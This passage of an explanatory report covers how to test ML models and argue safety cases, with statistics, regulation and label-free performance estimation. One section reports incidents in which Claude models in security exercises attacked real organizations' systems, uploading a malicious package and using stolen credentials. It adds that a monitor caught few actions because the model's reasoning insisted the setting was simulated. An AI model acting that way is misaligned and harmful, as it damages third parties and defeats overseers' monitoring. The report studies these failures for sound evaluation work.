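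Tests built from realistic conversations can still miss failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Old traffic also can't contain uses that a new model makes possible, or attacks that people will design for it. Outside testers who start from conversations with another company's model may have a further problem. Li and colleagues had models rewrite up to the last nine messages of such conversations, but the original model still affected how test-like they seemed.

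### When the exercise was real

A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat real use as a test. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained access to other organizations' systems during security exercises. Each model was told to find a hidden piece of information and that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

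Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the first account of three of these incidents, suggested that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. The later assessment withdrew that explanation because it relied too much on what the models had said about themselves. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from points in the transcript with stronger signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw each piece of evidence on its own were much more likely to take it as a sign that the systems were real. Anthropic concludes that the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue.

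Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Anthropic edited the transcript in several ways and measured how often the model still acted against the company's system.

| Change to the transcript | Still acted |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the company was years old | 67% |
| A notice on the system forbidding access | 23% |
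| A firm instruction from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

For this model, permission mattered far more than whether the target was real. Tests that varied only in realism would have missed this effect. The UK AI Security Institute also reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test. The testers had given it access on purpose, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

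Anthropic's pre-release tests had not predicted misbehaviour this severe. None of them included a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. A search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

A model's stated reasoning can also make safeguards less effective. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. The monitor flagged about 50% when Anthropic removed that reasoning and gave it only the instructions, actions and results.

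Anthropic has since built a simulated version of the exercise and added it to its pre-release tests. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The rates in ordinary use could be far lower, because the automated tester is designed to provoke harm and nobody knows how often such conditions arise. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated, and in these runs they were right. The test therefore can't show how often they would act harmfully on a real system they mistook for a simulation.

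## How much weight a safety case should give the score

No set of tests covers everything, so before a release somebody has to judge how far the available test results apply. A *safety case* puts that judgment in writing so that others can challenge it. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Developers of self-driving vehicles already have a standard for such arguments, UL 4600. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard as a way to argue that a single system is acceptable.

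### From a score to a claim

A safety case joins evidence to a claim by an argument. For a held-out score, it goes like this:

- Evidence: the classifier was at least 80% accurate at every held-out hospital.
- Argument: the new hospitals resemble the held-out ones.
- Claim: the classifier will be at least 80% accurate at the new hospitals.

The evidence can be flawless and the claim still false, because the score says nothing about the middle step.

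*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) proposes a document of this kind, called a Validity Case, for AI systems that affect people's access to jobs, health care and other services. In its main example, an employer has a model that accurately predicts which past employees stayed for a year. The employer wants to reject applicants with low scores, and its managers read a low score as a lack of diligence. The model's accuracy doesn't support the managers' interpretation or show that rejecting these applicants would improve recruitment. It also doesn't show that the model works for applicants in general, since the employer only has records of people it hired.

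An assessor who reads a Validity Case can reach four findings, each with its own consequence:

1. The claim has no defensible meaning. The institution must reformulate or withdraw it.
2. The claim is meaningful but the evidence is too thin. The institution must find more evidence, narrow the use or hold off.
3. The evidence supports a limited use. The institution may have that use only, with monitoring.
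4. The evidence contradicts the claim, or an important assumption fails. The institution must suspend the affected use, find out how far the problem extends and reconsider past decisions.

Nobody has yet shown that Validity Cases lead to better decisions, and Mukundan and colleagues say that this needs testing.

### Five passes and a hundred hospitals

Suppose a company has chest X-rays from five hospitals and trains a classifier to detect collapsed lungs. It leaves each hospital out of training in turn and tests on that hospital's X-rays, and accuracy is at least 80% at all five. It wants to install the classifier at a hundred more hospitals. The safety case might claim: "At each of the hundred hospitals on this list, the classifier will read at least 80% of adult chest X-rays correctly over the next year, and this is accurate enough for safe use."

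The company needs at least six assumptions to reach that conclusion from five passes. Safety engineers call a fact that would break the argument a *defeater*.

| Assumption | A possible defeater |
|---|---|
| Each score is close to the hospital's true accuracy | One hospital supplied only forty X-rays |
| The company didn't choose the model by these same scores | It kept the best of twenty settings and never nested the validation |
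| The final model behaves like the five tested models | With all five hospitals in training, it learned a different shortcut |
| The hundred hospitals are like random draws from the population that produced the five | The five are teaching hospitals and most of the hundred are small |
| Conditions stay the same for a year | A hospital buys new scanners |
| 80% accuracy makes the use safe | Most of the errors fall on untreated patients, who have no chest tube yet |

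Grant the company all six. By the pass-count formula given earlier, five passes out of five rule out only failure rates above 45%. Another way to see the problem is to ask what someone should expect who began with no idea of the failure rate and treated every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After K passes, that person expects a share 1/(K + 2) of new hospitals to fail, and the chance that all of m new hospitals pass is

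(K + 1)/(K + m + 1)

With K = 5 and m = 100, about 14 hospitals would fall below the bar, and the chance that none would is 6/106, or about 6%. A company with a long record of similar classifiers could base its starting estimate on that record instead of assuming no prior knowledge, but it would have to show the record.

So the claim as written fails even when judged generously, and it gets the second finding in Mukundan and colleagues' scheme. The five passes do support the weaker claim that the classifier is promising enough to try at more hospitals under conditions where its mistakes can't affect patients.

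### Fitting the permitted use to the evidence

The fourth assumption is the hardest to defend, but the company can partly avoid relying on it. If it draws 20 hospitals by lot from its list of a hundred and runs a silent trial at each, it doesn't have to assume that the hospitals it tests are a random sample of the hundred.

Suppose all 20 pass. If D of the hundred hospitals would fail, the chance that a random 20 includes none of them is

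C(100 − D, 20) / C(100, 20)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. This is 5.7% for D = 12 and 4.4% for D = 13. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most 12 of the other 80 hospitals would fail. Unlike the earlier calculation from five passes, this one tests the finished model and doesn't depend on where the original five hospitals came from.

Twelve hospitals where the classifier performs badly are still too many to justify using it untested. It would be sensible to permit live use at the 20 hospitals that passed, and at each of the other 80 only after a test on its own patients. A hospital could require at least 170 correct readings on 200 labelled X-rays. A classifier with a true accuracy of 80% there would pass by luck about 5% of the time. At 90% accuracy it would pass 99% of the time, but at 85% only slightly more than half the time, so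 hospitals with scores near the pass mark would have to label more images.

A random sample of 200 doesn't work for rare conditions. Pneumonia appears in 1.2% of the NIH X-rays, and at that rate the sample would contain two or three sick patients, far too few to estimate how many cases the classifier misses. The hospital would need to collect known cases separately and score them apart from the random sample.

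Suppose one of the 20 hospitals fails, and it is the only one with portable scanners. The company will want to exclude portable scanners and report no failures at the other 19. That restriction may be right, but the company chose it after seeing the result, and any hospital that fails has some feature the others lack. To support the narrower claim, the company needs to test the model at a new set of hospitals with fixed scanners.

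### Main evidence, a filter, or nothing

Some people would accept a held-out score as the main evidence, provided that the safety case limits the conditions in which the model will be used. Designers of self-driving cars call these limits the *operational design domain*, which includes the roads, weather and traffic in which a car may drive itself. Lin and colleagues argue that the limits are part of the claim, not a qualification to add later. For the X-ray classifier, the limits might specify adults, certain models of scanner and hospitals of a certain size. Within them, the assumption that the next hospital resembles the tested ones is much more plausible. The ECG study also supports this position, since leaving sources out removed most of the bias in ordinary validation.

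A boundary on where a model may be deployed excludes only the differences somebody thought of. A rule about scanners and age groups wouldn't have excluded the pneumonia networks that had learned to recognize hospitals. The case for relying on the score within such a boundary is also far stronger with 225 general practices than with five hospitals.

Others would use the score only to reject models. Their reason is that bad results carry more information than good ones. Suppose a model would fail at either 5% or 20% of hospitals, and the company wants to know which. The chances of each result at five hospitals are:

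| Failures among five hospitals | If 5% of all hospitals would fail | If 20% would fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 33% |
| One | 20% | 41% |
| Two or more | 2% | 26% |

A clean record is only 2.4 times as likely for the better model as for the worse one, so it does little to distinguish them. Two or more failures are about 12 times as likely for the worse model. A single failure is weaker evidence about the whole population, but it disproves a claim that the model works everywhere.

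Even as a filter, the score makes mistakes, as it did on Colored MNIST when it favoured networks that had learned almost nothing.

A third group gives the score no weight where there are adversaries, because an adaptive attacker will look for a domain that the tests left out. This seems right for a high score, which couldn't establish a safety case. But if a safeguard misses most of the prompts in a held-out collection, as the probe did with HarmBench, an attacker can copy those prompts, so a low score can be enough to defeat the safety case.

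Much of this disagreement goes away once the company specifies in the safety case who or what picks the next domain. If the company picks hospitals at random, the first position is reasonable. If hospitals sign up for reasons of their own, the company needs local tests before it can rely on the score. If an opponent chooses the domain, passes should get almost no weight.

### What regulators ask for

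Working groups chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake produced the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Companies whose general-purpose models pose what EU law calls systemic risk can follow the chapter to help show that they comply with the AI Act, although following it is not conclusive proof. Companies that follow it promise that their main model evaluations will be reproducible and have both internal and external validity.

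The glossary, as reproduced on the unofficial site artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines external validity as making results fit to use "as a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment". A company may show this by documenting the test environment, how it differs from real use and how diverse it is. The definition sets no minimum number of domains and no pass mark. A leave-one-dataset-out score could count towards diversity, but the company would still have to describe how the tests differ from real use. If it tested a prompt classifier on 17 datasets and then moved it to an agent, it would have to state that the agent's tool outputs look unlike most of the test prompts.

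Other parts of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* require more than a held-out score can provide. Tests must match the model's expected use, including the tools it will have, and must reduce the risk that it deliberately underperforms. A company whose case depends on a safeguard must test that safeguard under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking, and consider how likely it is to become less effective later. The Code is therefore close to the third position on attackers.

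In January 2025, the US FDA issued draft guidance on AI medical devices. It says that test data should generally come from sites not used in development, and that developers should have no access to those data while building the model. A single test site is generally not enough, but at least three geographically diverse US sites "may be appropriate". The FDA also asks for results broken down by site, equipment and patient group, and for a study plan fixed in advance. It says the company shouldn't adjust the model after seeing the test results.

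A leave-one-hospital-out score doesn't meet the first of these recommendations, because the final model trains on every hospital. The company with five hospitals would have to keep some of them out of development or find new ones. Three sites don't provide a statistical guarantee, and the FDA doesn't say they do. By the pass-count formula, three passes are compatible with failure at up to 63% of hospitals. The FDA asks for a mix of settings, such as academic and community hospitals, and warns that a shortcut is especially hard to find if it occurs in both the development and the test data. One of its examples is a ruler that appears in photographs of melanomas.

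The draft isn't binding, and the FDA put the final version on the B-list of its planned guidance. But the agency has made a similar recommendation in final guidance. King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*, a law firm's summary of rules for planned updates to AI devices, reports that test data should generally come from multiple sites that supplied no training or tuning data.

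### Evidence to put beside the score

The other evidence in a safety case should cover the assumptions that the held-out score leaves open.

| Evidence | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled sample from the new site | Accuracy of the finished model on local patients | Costly, and slow for rare conditions |
| Staged release | Real use at a few sites before many | The first sites may be unusually well run |
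| Red-teaming | Failures that somebody is trying to cause | Finding none may only mean that the search was weak |
| Monitoring | Changes after release | Unnoticed failures don't enter the records |
| Estimates from unlabelled data | An early warning without local labels | Can stay high when a shortcut breaks |

Staged release improves the forecast and limits the harm if the forecast is wrong. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) includes phased access among the measures that developers of general-purpose models can take. Drawing the first hospitals by lot matters for the X-ray company because the first to volunteer are likely to have good scanners and keen staff.

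A *red team* deliberately searches for failures, and finding one proves that it exists. If the team finds none, its search supports the safety case only for attackers with similar skill, time and access. Under the EU Code, testers should therefore match the abilities of the people who might misuse the model, and 20 working days is a suitable minimum for most evaluations. For the X-ray classifier, the nearest equivalent to red-teaming is a stress test on collapsed lungs without chest tubes.

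Monitoring data come from real use, but Lin and colleagues warn that organizations often collect them for other purposes. California, for example, published how often companies' self-driving test cars disengaged from automated driving. A company that tests on quiet roads may report fewer disengagements than an equally good rival that tests in a busy city. Lin and colleagues want evaluators to state, before comparing systems, what ability the events measure, how many opportunities there were for an event, which conditions the data cover, how events got into the records and who controlled the data.

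How events get into the records matters a great deal in a hospital. Suppose the classifier reads 10,000 X-rays, 200 of which show a collapsed lung. It finds 170 and misses 30, but staff later discover only ten of the misses. The recorded detection rate will be 170 of 180, or 94%, when the true rate is 85%. To correct this, doctors would have to reread a random sample of the X-rays that the classifier cleared. Only about three in every thousand would contain a missed case, so even a decent estimate would require rereading a lot of them.

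Claims about rare disasters take far more data to check. Lin and colleagues cite an estimate that it takes hundreds of millions of miles to show differences in severe outcomes between drivers. One study of Waymo's driverless cars covered 7.14 million miles. The operator also holds the best records, so outsiders may need its help to check its claims.

### Estimating performance without labels

Labels are expensive, so researchers have tried to estimate a model's accuracy at a new site from unlabelled data. Most methods start from the model's confidence. A network might give a 90% probability to its answer for one image and 60% for another, and if those probabilities are right, its accuracy is their average. A common variant, average thresholded confidence (ATC), sets a confidence threshold so that the share of familiar images above it equals the model's accuracy on those images. If 82% of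 the images from a new hospital are above that threshold, ATC estimates an accuracy of 82%.

In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten such methods on 29 datasets, using 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they ranked the models by estimated performance and by true accuracy, then computed Spearman's rank correlation between the two. They called a method effective if the correlation exceeded 0.7. "Agreement" is the method of Baek and colleagues, which counts how often pairs of networks give the same answer.

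| Test data | ATC | Agreement | Average of ten methods | Effective methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with artificial corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 9 |
| ImageNet with artificial corruptions | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 4 |
| NICO++ (new backgrounds) | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 9 |
| WILDS wildlife photos, new cameras | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Terra Incognita, new cameras | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0 |
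| WILDS tumour images, new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 0.19 | 2 |
| CheXpert chest X-rays, worst patient group | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.25 | 1 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that current methods work on synthetic corruptions but generally fail on natural shifts, though their full results don't divide that cleanly. Only four methods worked on corrupted ImageNet, while nine worked on NICO++, where the shift is natural. The averages are also misleadingly low because one method, MDE, ranked models backwards on most datasets. Without it, the average for corrupted CIFAR-10 would be 0.92.

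The results for new cameras and a new hospital are still discouraging, and these are the shifts a safety case is most likely to involve. On the tumour images, the agreement method tended to rank worse models above better ones. Earlier studies often reported correlations above 0.95, but some compared only models with the same architecture, and some also relied on R², which doesn't distinguish positive from negative correlations. In one test on PACS, R² was 0.88 although the rank correlation was −0.91.

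Yu and colleagues suspect that spurious correlations cause many of the failures, because a model that relies on a shortcut can be confidently wrong. In the chest-tube example, suppose the network that gives the tube and the lung equal weight is 92% accurate at the training hospitals and its confidence there is perfectly calibrated. At the hospital where the tube's link to the label reverses (b = −0.5), its accuracy falls to 64%, but its average confidence falls only to about 84%.

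*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) introduces MOVAL, a newer method for estimating a model's performance that corrects the model's confidence separately for each class. This helps when one class is rare. If 3% of patients have a collapsed lung, a classifier that calls everyone healthy is 97% accurate but finds none of the cases, so a hospital needs an estimate of the share of cases found. MOVAL provides one, and it cut estimation error by 43% compared with earlier methods on real-world classification tasks. It is mainly meant for changes in how images are taken, such as a new scanner.

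*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents FRAP, which estimates a model's performance using a second model trained on much broader data, such as CLIP. FRAP rescales CLIP's confidence to match that of the model under test, blends the two sets of predictions and measures how well the tested model agrees with the blend. Its average error was 6.53 percentage points, barely better than the 6.72 of the best earlier method, and rose to 7.32 when another vision-language model replaced CLIP. With errors of that size, an estimate of 84% can't show that a model meets an 80% threshold at a particular hospital.

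FRAP's designers also limit it to shifts in the inputs. Like the distance measures discussed earlier, it can't detect a change in how images relate to labels if the images look familiar. More unlabelled images wouldn't help because, as Mukundan and colleagues point out, when two explanations fit all the observations equally well, more observations of the same kind can't show which is right.

These estimates can still save work. The X-ray company could compute one for each of its hundred hospitals and label images first where the estimate is lowest. It shouldn't let a hospital skip the labelled test because its estimate is high.
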